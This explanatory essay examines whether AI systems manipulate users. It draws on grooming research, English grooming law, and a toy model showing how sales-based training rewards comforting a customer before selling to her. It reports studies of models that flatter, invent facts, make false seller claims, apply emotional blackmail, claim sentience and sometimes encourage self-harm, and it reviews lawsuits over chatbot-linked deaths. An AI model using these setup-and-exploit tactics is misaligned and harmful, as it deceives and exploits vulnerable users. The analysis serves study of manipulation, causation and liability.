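In *I Knew It All Along*, Winters and Jeglic (2016) tested whether people overestimate what they would have noticed. They randomly gave 526 students one of several versions of a story about John, a teacher who coaches a boy called Robbie at baseball. In one version, John hugs the players, goes with them to the bathroom, always offers Robbie a lift home and has him sit on his lap. Students who read this version rated the likelihood that John was a child molester at an average of 31 on a scale from 0 to 100. Other students read the same story with a final paragraph reporting that John had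 been convicted of molesting 20 children, including Robbie. Their ratings averaged 61, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the outcome and give the rating they would have given without it.

A third version left out the grooming behaviour, and its average rating was 17. Including the behaviour therefore raised the rating by 14 points, while knowing the outcome raised it by 30. Students who knew the outcome were also more likely to call some of John's behaviour inappropriate, although both groups had read about the same behaviour.

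Even the 14-point difference may depend on the most blatant details. In *Stages of Sexual Grooming* (Winters and Jeglic, 2016), 393 students read new versions of the story that left out the lap and the lifts home and added things like gifts for favoured players. The average rating was 17 with every stage of grooming included and 13 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the only suspicious behaviour was building trust through special attention and gifts, the stage most like Dana's three weeks, the average was 14, barely above the rating with no grooming. Many of the students attended a university that specialises in criminal justice, so they may have been more alert than most people.

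The low ratings were not necessarily mistakes. Most coaches who hug their players are not abusers, and Winters and Jeglic say that many of these behaviours look innocent. John's conviction is strong evidence of what his hugs were for, so it is reasonable to think differently about them afterwards. But it is a mistake to believe that people could have identified him as an abuser from the hugs alone.

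Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) says it can involve distorted memories, a belief that the event was always likely, or too much faith in one's own power to predict it. Dana might remember doubts she never had, decide that the sale was bound to happen, and blame herself for not seeing it coming. The belief that the sale was bound to happen would be especially misleading in OPPORTUNISTIC.

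The experiments don't show how often people imagine a plan that didn't exist, because no participant read about a coach whose affection was sincere until an opportunity came along. If readers of such a story judged his early kindness to be grooming as often as participants judged John's to be, that would suggest people infer the plan from the outcome, and a court could make the same error about Dana's assistant.

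### How English law reaches the early stage

English law mostly avoids deciding whether the early kindness was itself sinister. Under section 15 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, an adult who has already been in contact with a child under 16 commits an offence by meeting the child, or travelling to do so, intending to commit a sexual offence. The adult has a defence if they reasonably believed that the child was 16 or over. The official notes to the section say that the earlier contact could be as ordinary as swimming lessons, and that the intended offence doesn't have to take place. The law originally required contact on at least two earlier occasions, but the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* reduced this to one. *Rape and Sexual Offences*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, states that arranging to meet the child is now also enough and that the maximum sentence is ten years.

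The Court of Appeal's *HG v The Queen* (2010) explains what the prosecution has to prove. A man collected a friend's 12-year-old daughter from school and took her home, where her mother found him hiding behind a bed. A jury convicted him of sexually assaulting the girl that day and of the section 15 offence, but acquitted him of four assaults she said he had committed in the days before. He argued that the section 15 conviction couldn't stand without those earlier assaults.

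The Court of Appeal disagreed. It noted that the word "grooming" appears only in the section's heading and that the earlier contact needn't be sexual. Parliament aimed to punish people who develop a relationship, "whether innocently or otherwise", and then use it for sexual offending. But the adult must intend to offend by the time of the journey or the meeting. If he forms that intention during a meeting that began innocently, he is guilty only of whatever offence he then commits or attempts. The man was sentenced to four years for the section 15 offence and one year for the assault, to run at the same time.

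If the four versions of Dana's story involved a child and a sexual offence instead of Dana and the fund, section 15 would apply to PLANNED before any abuse happened. It would also apply to HALFWAY, because the earlier contact can be an innocent friendship as long as the adult forms the intention before the meeting. It wouldn't apply to OPPORTUNISTIC, where the adult first thinks of the abuse during the meeting. In ABANDONED, the adult would already have committed the offence if they turned back at the railway station, but not if they gave up the plan before arranging or setting out to meet the child.

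Since 29 June 2026, section 83 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has required courts to treat grooming as an aggravating factor when they sentence adults for many sexual offences against children. This applies even if somebody else did the grooming, provided the offender knew about it or could reasonably have been expected to know. Such an offender resembles State A in Haeg's Treaty case, except that State A knew nothing. Haeg thinks the later act makes the earlier wrong graver. This law instead treats the later offence as more serious, so a judge doesn't have to reassess how wrong the grooming was.

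The judge still has to decide whether there was any grooming, and section 83 doesn't define it. The CPS describes it as developing a young person's trust "in order to" engage in illegal sexual activity, or so that others can. By that definition, affection that was sincere when the adult gave it was not grooming, even if the adult later abused the trust it created.

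## Two-stage manipulation by a trained system that has no plan

So far, whether the assistant's early comfort was manipulative has depended mostly on what the assistant intended. But training that rewards the outcome of a whole conversation can produce an AI system that comforts a customer and later sells to her, even if neither the system nor its makers planned the combination.

In another version of Dana's case, TRAINED, a company trains its assistant on millions of long practice conversations and scores each one only by whether the customer bought a fund. Nobody tells the assistant to comfort customers first. Some conversations happen to begin with comfort, and these end in a sale more often than the others, so training makes the assistant more likely to begin that way. By the time Dana talks to it, it comforts lonely people for weeks before it mentions money.

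### A two-turn example

A system's *policy* is the learned rule it uses to choose what to say in each state of a conversation. A small example with invented numbers shows when training favours a policy that includes a setup move.

In each of two turns, the assistant can either ask the user to buy something or make a setup move. A request succeeds with probability 0.1 if the user is in their normal state and 0.5 if they are vulnerable. A setup move makes the user vulnerable with probability 0.6. Each sale earns 1 point and a setup move earns nothing. Training multiplies points from the second turn by g, a weight between 0 and 1.

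After a setup move, the chance that the request succeeds is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

| First turn | Second turn | Expected points | If g = 1 | If g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Request | 0.1 + 0.1g | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Setup move | Request | 0.34g | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Request | Setup move | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Setup move | Setup move | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting with a setup move is best when 0.34g > 0.1 + 0.1g, which means g must be above about 0.42. If only the current turn counts, g is 0 and the setup move is never best.

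Suppose g is 1 and the untrained assistant opens half of its conversations with a request and half with a setup move, then makes a request in all of them. In 1,000 conversations, the 500 that open with a request will produce about 100 sales, and the 500 that open with a setup move will produce about 170. Training then makes the assistant more likely to repeat what it said in the conversations that scored well, including the opening. Nobody has to label the opening as a setup move, and the assistant doesn't need a concept of vulnerability.

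The same reasoning works for other numbers. If a request normally succeeds with probability p, succeeds with probability q when the user is vulnerable, and the setup move works with probability s, then setting up first wins when

g > p / (s(q − p))

The top of the fraction is what the assistant gives up by not asking immediately, and the bottom is how much the setup move improves the later request. Suppose the fund were good enough that 30 percent of people in their normal state would buy it, while vulnerable people still bought it half the time. The threshold would then be 2.5, which g can't reach, so training would never favour the setup move. Scoring by sales therefore encourages weakening customers most when they would normally refuse the product.

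Longer conversations lower the threshold because, if the vulnerability lasts and the assistant can keep asking, a single setup move helps with several requests. Setting up first works better once g exceeds about 0.32 with three turns, or about 0.29 with very many turns.

Scoring each turn separately removes this incentive but may not prevent the pattern. Suppose users rate every reply, and a comforting reply scores 0.15 because people like it, while a request scores 0.1. Training then favours comfort even when g is 0, and any reliance that develops is a side effect, as in UNWITTING. A later request could still succeed because of that reliance.

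### Evolving a sequence of emotions

The haggling study *EvoEmo* put this kind of selection into practice. Its buyers were language models. The researchers evolved a policy for choosing which emotion the buyer should express next, without retraining the models. The choices were anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and a neutral state. For each emotion, the policy gave the probability of moving to each of the others. At every turn, the software drew an emotion and told the model, for example, that it felt angry.

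A population of these policies haggled with seller models over goods from Craigslist listings. Each negotiation scored the buyer's savings divided by 1 + log(number of rounds), or zero if it failed. The researchers kept the best policies, recombined and randomly altered the others, and repeated the process. They scored only the outcome, so an early display of anger would tend to survive only if the negotiations containing it ended well.

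The penalty for taking longer was mild. With natural logarithms, a ten-round deal needs savings only about 18 percent higher than a six-round deal to earn the same score. A policy could therefore use some early rounds for moves that increased savings only later and still score well.

GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played buyer and seller, and each of the nine pairings negotiated over 20 items. The researchers compared the evolved policies with buyers that received no emotional instructions and buyers that kept the same emotion throughout. The evolved policies saved the most money in all nine pairings, reached a deal almost every time and needed fewer rounds. Average savings rose from 11.4 percent of the asking price after one cycle of evolution to 41.7 percent after five, and were 40.1 percent after ten.

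Since the evolved sequences did better than any constant emotion, changing emotions during a negotiation seems to help. It is less clear that the early emotions weakened the seller's resistance to later offers. Playing the same emotions in a random order could test this. If the evolved order got better prices than the random one, that would be evidence that the early emotions affected how well the later moves worked. The policies also faced the same opponents in the tests as during evolution, so some of the gain may not carry over to other sellers, and human sellers may react quite differently.

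When buyers expressed the same emotion throughout, GPT-5-mini sellers conceded more to anger and disgust, while DeepSeek sellers conceded more to sadness and fear. Evolution could therefore fit a policy to its opponent's weakness without anyone identifying it beforehand.

The study also reports manipulation by the sellers. One threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and others made false claims about an item's condition or the demand for it. The study attributes this to the optimisation, but the researchers evolved only the buyers' policies. The sellers were ordinary models with no emotional instructions, so their tactics show what such models already do when asked to sell, perhaps in response to emotional buyers. The buyers are better evidence of learned manipulation, because the optimisation favoured displays of emotion that got them a good deal.

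### Manipulation in models given a goal

The CogManip benchmark by Yue and colleagues tests models that have already been trained. Each scenario gives the assistant a main objective that the simulated user can't see. The assistant writes private reasoning and a reply, and the user sees only the reply. A judge model reads both and scores each of 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150.

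Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 all had average manipulation scores above 30. They were also four of the top five among the 12 models with a public ranking of general ability. The other, GPT-5.4, scored much lower for manipulation, so capable models aren't necessarily manipulative. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies across all the models. No model flatly denied facts in 13,000 dialogues.

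The scores cover whole dialogues, but Yue and colleagues also analysed when each strategy appeared. Vague answers, agreement with the user's views and attempts to reframe the problem were most common early. Invented facts and false claims of authority peaked in the middle, and fostering dependence and emotional blackmail came mainly towards the end. They interpret this as a staged process in which the model first defines the issue, then shapes what the user believes, and finally applies emotional pressure.

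We can't tell from the timing alone whether the early strategies made the later ones work, even though the order looks like setup followed by exploitation. The pattern also combines many dialogues, few of which may contain the whole sequence. Encouraging dependence may come late because the end of a conversation is a natural time to invite someone back. To test for a two-stage pattern, researchers could replace the early turns with neutral ones, keep the final message the same, and see whether the user still gives in.

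Yue and colleagues also changed the objectives of two models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to prioritize a particular result, such as steering the user to one option or keeping them talking, its average score for fostering dependence rose by 0.70 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. When they told it to respect the user's autonomy, the scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Some of the instructions explicitly asked for more dependence, so part of the increase in dependence was obedience. But the increase in emotional blackmail suggests that a model given only a goal may choose manipulative means on its own. With GPT-5.4, neither kind of instruction much affected how well the simulated user resisted.

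Someone wrote these goals into a prompt, where an auditor could find them. In TRAINED, the assistant's prompt might contain only an instruction to be helpful, so an auditor would have to know how the company had scored the practice conversations.

### Recklessness and indifference

TRAINED resembles PLANNED in that the assistant comforts Dana because comfort leads to sales, but as in OPPORTUNISTIC, nobody intended to exploit her on the first evening. Under theories that require intention, this probably wouldn't count as manipulation. But if the requirement were dropped and not replaced, too many things would count. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives the example of Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger resembling his ex-partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his judgement, but hasn't manipulated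 him.

The philosopher Marcia Baron proposes a weaker requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do something and "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". The manipulator needn't be aware of having that aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. If a present can be a setup move without the giver realising it, manipulation doesn't require a conscious plan.

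Joan does want her relatives' attention, though, while it is doubtful that the assistant wants anything. Baron's account fits the company better, since it wanted sales and may not have cared how the assistant made them. Suppose another company tests its assistant thoroughly, misses the problem through bad luck, and releases a system that behaves identically. That company wasn't reckless, so on this account its assistant doesn't manipulate anyone, even though its customers receive the same messages and lose the same money. Recklessness seems better suited to judging the company than to describing what happened to Dana.

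Michael Klenk argues instead, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, that someone acts manipulatively if they aim to make a person do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons the person has for it. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he argues that people can therefore manipulate unintentionally when they sulk, charm or apply pressure because they are consumed by a need to get what they want.

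This definition still requires an aim. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, requires only that the influence has a function. The function of YouTube's "watch next" system, for example, is to keep people watching, and it selects videos without regard to whether they give viewers a reason to watch. Klenk now calls this disregard *indifference* instead of "carelessness", which wrongly suggested that manipulators don't plan carefully.

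The assistant in TRAINED is indifferent in this sense, because its training gave a sale the same score whether the customer had understood the fees or had just trusted the assistant. Both the comfort and the request therefore count as manipulative, whether or not the assistant intended to manipulate.

Under Klenk's definition, almost anything such a system does may count as manipulation, which is a problem for the definition. For example, a mathematics tutor trained only to raise test scores gives clear explanations because they raise scores, and training would have replaced them with something else if that had worked better. By the definition, the tutor seems to manipulate its pupils. A defender could reply that clear explanations raise scores by helping pupils see the reasons for an answer, so the tutor gives them partly because they reveal reasons. But this reply would also excuse a politician,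 in an example Klenk takes from Moti Gorin, who gives voters good arguments only because good arguments win votes. Klenk thinks she is manipulative.

Klenk acknowledges that his account may classify too many generative AI systems as manipulative. This is less of a problem for him because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Parents, for instance, often influence small children without explaining their reasons. But then calling the assistant manipulative doesn't explain what is wrong with how it treats Dana, or why the tutor's pupils have no grounds for complaint.

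### Function without intention

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* proposes a stricter test that also does not require intention. Under this test, behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency is part of the reason the behaviour exists. In the paper's example, an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to recommend videos that interest people. The algorithm learns to show extremist propaganda with advertisements for guns, because viewers keep watching even when the videos repel them. The engineer never intended this, but the algorithm shows the videos partly because they hold people's attention in a way that bypasses their judgement. By contrast, the stranger's appearance is not explained by its effect on Daniel.

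The two-turn example shows how the test applies to TRAINED. If vulnerable users were no more likely to buy than anyone else, a setup move followed by a request would earn only 0.1g, which is always less than two requests would earn. Training therefore keeps the setup move only because of the vulnerability it creates. When users rate each reply, training can keep comforting replies because people like them, even if nobody ever exploits the users' reliance. The test can therefore distinguish TRAINED from UNWITTING even if the messages are identical.

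Many real systems would fall between the two. Suppose a company trains a companion app to get users to renew their subscriptions. Some users renew because they enjoy the conversations, and others because they can't bear to stop. Both kinds of renewal help explain why the app is warm. Since the test requires only a partial explanation, the app's warmth could count as manipulative even if most users are happy with it.

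Natural selection creates a problem for the function view. Crying in babies probably evolved in part because it gets adults to act before they think, so the view seems to imply that babies manipulate their parents by crying. Its supporters could accept this and say that such manipulation is harmless, or they could add a further requirement, such as that manipulation must leave the person who responds worse off.

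The word "bypass" also fits poorly, because Dana may think about the fund for days but start from misplaced trust. The test would fit two-stage patterns better if its criterion were whether the behaviour exists partly because it makes people easier to influence against their interests.

### Something like manipulation

Another option is to keep the requirement of intention and say that machines do something similar to manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sven Nyholm holds that technologies can exert "manipulation-like" influences. The encyclopedia also describes the function view as one on which machines manipulate in a looser sense, although according to Cardiff University's article, algorithms really can manipulate people.

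Nyholm's term marks a real difference between the cases. In PLANNED, if the assistant has intentions like those of a human adviser, Dana can resent it for pretending to care about her while it waited to sell her something. In TRAINED, the assistant may not have pretended at all. She can still make a different complaint, that the company trained the assistant carelessly.

However, the term "manipulation-like influence" doesn't settle whether such influence calls for the same protections as manipulation. If it does, the choice of word matters little. Anyone who favours weaker protections has to explain why Dana deserves less protection when her reliance and her losses are the same. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 partly support equal treatment, since they also cover techniques that a system learns in training.

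A company can reduce the incentive without deciding what to call the behaviour. Suppose it scored only sales that customers didn't later cancel, and that vulnerable customers cancelled half of their purchases while others cancelled none. In the two-turn example, setting up first would then earn 0.19g, which can never exceed the 0.1 + 0.1g from two requests. But this relies on customers noticing their mistake and feeling able to undo it. If Dana still trusts the assistant a month later, she may keep the fund, and the sale will still be rewarded in training.

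## How to tell whether the AI system caused the user's vulnerable state

In TRAINED, training favours comfort because comfort makes customers, on average, easier to sell to. That doesn't prove comfort made Dana easier to sell to. She was newly widowed, and she might have stopped ringing her sister and become just as easy to persuade without ever opening the app. The company will probably argue this if she complains.

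### What the conversations leave out

Lonely and distressed people seek out chatbots, so chatbots can appear to have harmed their users even when they haven't. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely, and that half of the lonely adults and one in eight of the others use a chatbot. There would be 200 users, 100 of them lonely. In a survey, 50 percent of users and 12.5 percent of non-users would be lonely, even if chatbots had not changed anyone's mood.

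Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism and social network size helped predict it. This suggests that much of users' loneliness has sources other than chatbot use, though a survey of people who already use chatbots can't show how lonely they were before they started.

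The user and the system also influence each other. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, cites clinical work suggesting that feedback loops drive some of the harm. Suppose Dana writes something sad, the assistant answers warmly, and she writes something longer and sadder. Her second message is partly an effect of the assistant's reply, so the company can't treat everything she wrote as independent of the assistant. Equally, the assistant might not have answered so warmly if she hadn't written the first message.

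A transcript also contains only the conversation that took place, so it can't show whether Dana would have rung her sister if the assistant had suggested it on the tenth evening. An engineer could rerun the system from that evening and collect other replies it might have given, but couldn't observe how Dana would have responded to them at the time.

### But-for causation

Something is a *but-for cause* of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test that links a setup move to a later request has the same form, but here the effect is Dana's state rather than her answer. The result again depends on the baseline, which is what we imagine in place of the assistant.

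The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two separate fires reach a house at the same moment, and either would have destroyed it, neither is a but-for cause, although the fires plainly destroyed the house. Similarly, Dana might have spent her evenings with two companion apps, either of which would have been enough to stop her ringing her sister. Each company could truthfully say that she would have stopped calling even without its app.

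One way to repair the test is to find a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm, and to count as a cause each condition that the set needed. Dana's grief and the first app were enough together, but her grief alone was not, so the first app was a cause. The second app was a cause for the same reason. But if grief alone would have stopped her from ringing, an app counts as a cause only if it would have been enough without the grief.

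In California, where many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are pending, juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, even if it wasn't the only cause. The standard jury instruction normally adds that conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. So except in cases like the two fires, a jury still has to decide whether the harm would have happened anyway.

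### The probability of causation

Although nobody can observe Dana's life without the assistant, researchers can compare groups of people. For someone who was exposed to a possible cause and then came to harm, the *probability of causation* is

(risk if exposed − risk if unexposed) / risk if exposed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 percent of people who use a certain companion app become dependent on a chatbot within a year, and that 30 percent of comparable people who don't use the app become dependent on some other chatbot. The probability of causation is (50 − 30) / 50, or 40 percent. Out of 1,000 users, 500 become dependent, but 300 of them would have done so anyway, so the app caused the dependence of the other 200.

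In a civil case, the person suing normally has to show a probability above 50 percent that the defendant caused the harm. With only these figures as evidence, that probability is 40 percent for each of the 500 dependent users, so all of them would lose, including the 200 whom the app made dependent. The probability passes 50 percent only if exposure more than doubles the risk. A regulator deciding whether to restrict the app has an easier task, because 200 extra cases per 1,000 users is clear evidence of harm even if nobody can identify the 200.

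The calculation assumes that the two groups were alike apart from the exposure, which is untrue of the lonely users in the survey example. It also assumes that the app never prevents anyone from becoming dependent. Suppose it made 300 people dependent but prevented 100 others from becoming so. The totals would still be 500 and 300, but the app would have caused 300 of the 500 cases, or 60 percent.

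The formula also leaves out people who would have become dependent eventually but whom the app made dependent sooner or more severely, and people for whom the app and something else were each enough to cause dependence. If the groups are comparable, 40 percent is therefore a minimum.

It is also an average, and it can conceal large differences between users. Suppose that half of the people in each group were lonely at the start:

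| Users | Dependent with the app | Dependent without it | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely at the start | 60 percent | 50 percent | 17 percent |
| Not lonely at the start | 40 percent | 10 percent | 75 percent |
| Everyone | 50 percent | 30 percent | 40 percent |

A user who wasn't lonely could now win a case on the figures alone, but a lonely user would have a much weaker case than before. When a user already had one vulnerability, it is harder to prove that the app created another, because the company can point to the existing one.

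Evidence about the individual can change the conclusion. The case that the assistant caused Dana's state would be stronger if she had been recovering until she started using it, or if she rang her sister whenever the service was down and stopped ringing when it came back. Similarly, doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a side effect stop the drug, see whether the patient improves, and sometimes start it again to see whether the side effect returns.

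### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Random assignment makes groups comparable, so trials can estimate the risks that surveys can't. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss daily personal topics, daily impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

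By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. Every participant used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group that went without it. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, holidays or the change of season could explain both results.

The differences between the assigned groups were small and didn't all go in the same direction. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. But people with the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If the voice caused that extra use, holding time constant removes part of the voice's effect.

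The result that sounds most like proof of harm doesn't show that heavy use of ChatGPT caused the harm. People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, averaging from about 1 to 28 minutes a day, and someone having a bad month might both talk to ChatGPT for longer and become lonelier. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions that the researchers registered in advance, which were about voice and topic, not heavy use.

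The trial may also have missed some early dependence, because the researchers first measured it after participants had used ChatGPT for a week. Any dependence that formed during that week counts as part of the baseline. Average dependence at that point was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Trials of relationship-seeking models

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal matters and the other half government policy.

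Participants rated their attachment on scales from 0 to 100. Compared with those who talked to relationship-avoiding versions, those who talked to relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and felt 10 points better understood. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Because participants were assigned to versions at random, the model's behaviour very probably caused these differences. Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking model and lower with the most relationship-seeking one.

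In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, participants grew sadder about parting with the assistant, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access. An assistant can therefore become harder to give up while it becomes less enjoyable to use.

Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). Participants did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Giving a model memories of earlier conversations mostly made no difference to attachment or health, which is some evidence against the idea that Dana relies on the assistant because it remembers her husband's name.

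People who discussed personal matters for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the personal conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second trial who talked to the model only once. The policy group had better emotional health than these people, and the personal group had about the same. The personal conversations may therefore have kept people from improving without making them worse. But people were not randomly assigned to the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

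The researchers also counted participants who liked the conversations less over time but grew sadder when they ended. They treat this pattern as a sign that dependency is forming, and 23 percent of participants showed it. There was one extra case for every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The effect was stronger, with one extra case for every 11 people, when the researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version to people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

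Combined with the odds ratios that Kirk and colleagues report, these figures give a rough probability of causation:

| Comparison | Risk if exposed | Risk if unexposed | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding | 25 percent | 21 percent | About 17 percent |
| Relationship-seeking and personal, or relationship-avoiding and policy | 27 percent | 18 percent | About a third |

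A user who showed the pattern could not prove from this trial alone that the model's warmth more likely than not caused it. Both groups used an AI system every weekday, so the comparison is useful for judging a complaint that the company should have built a more reserved assistant. It is much less useful for judging whether the user would have been better off with no assistant.

Trials of this size also can't measure rare, severe harms. If a month of use triggered a psychotic episode in one person in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would have about an 82 percent chance of including no cases. Across 100 million users, the same risk would mean 10,000 episodes.

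### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Researchers have instead studied severe harm by starting with people who say they suffered it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who had reported psychological harm or whose families had reported it. A language model labelled each message with a list of 28 codes, and in a sample of 560 messages it agreed with the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time.

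More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages flattered or affirmed the user, and 21 percent implied that the chatbot was sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 percent of the users' messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it back within the next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have been more likely both to express romantic interest and to stay longer.

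Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10 percent. Moore and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how often the chatbot encouraged users' violent thoughts, a third of cases in one place and 17 percent in another.

The study has no comparison group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study can't show whether these chatbots flattered their users unusually often. If chatbots flatter everyone at the same rate, flattery alone doesn't explain why these 19 people became deluded, though it might still have triggered delusions in people who were already susceptible. Moore and colleagues say their results are correlational and that they mostly lacked diagnoses and information about outcomes.

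Logs are much better evidence of what happened inside a conversation. They can show who first raised an idea, whether the chatbot ever challenged it, and how the user's beliefs changed from week to week. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. A log of that change makes it hard to argue that the participant arrived with the belief. In other cases a log could show that the chatbot didn't cause the delusion, for example if the user's first message already contained all of it.

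Even a complete log doesn't show what else was happening in the person's life. Another participant talked to a chatbot about the hallucinogenic drug DMT, mistaken psychiatric diagnoses and new discoveries in physics, then tried to found a church. A reader can't tell from the messages how much drugs or illness contributed, or whether friends were encouraging the same ideas.

Researchers could learn more by comparing these logs with those of similar users who did not become deluded. The probability of causation equals 1 − 1/R, where R is the risk if exposed divided by the risk if unexposed. For a rare harm, researchers can estimate R from this kind of comparison without following millions of users. If the deluded users' chatbots had been much more flattering, researchers would still have to check that the delusions hadn't prompted the flattery.

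### Arguments about causation in court

People suing chatbot companies have to show how the technology harmed a particular person. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*, John Wihbey, a professor of media and technology at Northeastern University, says this is "not that easy to prove", so he doubts that they will win case after case.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, his estate's complaint alleges that ChatGPT convinced him his mother was trying to kill him, and that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with it. But the complaint also says he was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world ChatGPT built up, and mentions a divorce and alcohol abuse. OpenAI could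 use this to argue that he would have become dangerous anyway. The estate could answer that even if he was ready to believe a delusion, the one about his mother came from ChatGPT.

The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in Lebanon in April 2026, point to how he changed as evidence of ChatGPT's influence. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they say he had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for things like homework and hiking routes. In January 2026 he began asking it about Stoicism, and they allege that over the next three months it led him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death. They also say that police found no family conflict and named the conversations as a contributing factor.

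If the family's account is right, a long-standing illness is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to rule out that another cause began that winter, or that his new interest in philosophy was an early sign of distress. The logs help show what ChatGPT contributed. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

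Other plaintiffs accept that the AI system didn't cause their initial vulnerability. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT worsened delusions he had already shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He has to separate the harm ChatGPT added from the course his illness would have taken anyway, but he doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused the illness.

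Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's response in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. OpenAI said that, to the extent there was any "cause", his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. ChatGPT could still be a but-for cause, since his use of it and its replies could both have been necessary, however the blame is divided between them.

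In the suits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have warned the police after its safety system flagged the attacker's account for conversations about gun violence. This is another kind of causal claim, because the plaintiffs don't have to prove that ChatGPT changed the attacker's mind, but they do have to show that a warning would probably have prevented the attack. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies it had a duty to warn. OpenAI also says that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before the attack, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Those facts would weaken a claim that ChatGPT drove the attacker to violence, but light use just before an attack doesn't show that an earlier warning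 would have failed.

Many of the cases are still at an early stage. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). There were 33 by 1 December, including the Habib case, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In April a federal judge ruled that the Soelberg estate's suit could continue alongside a state suit over the mother's death, but he did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

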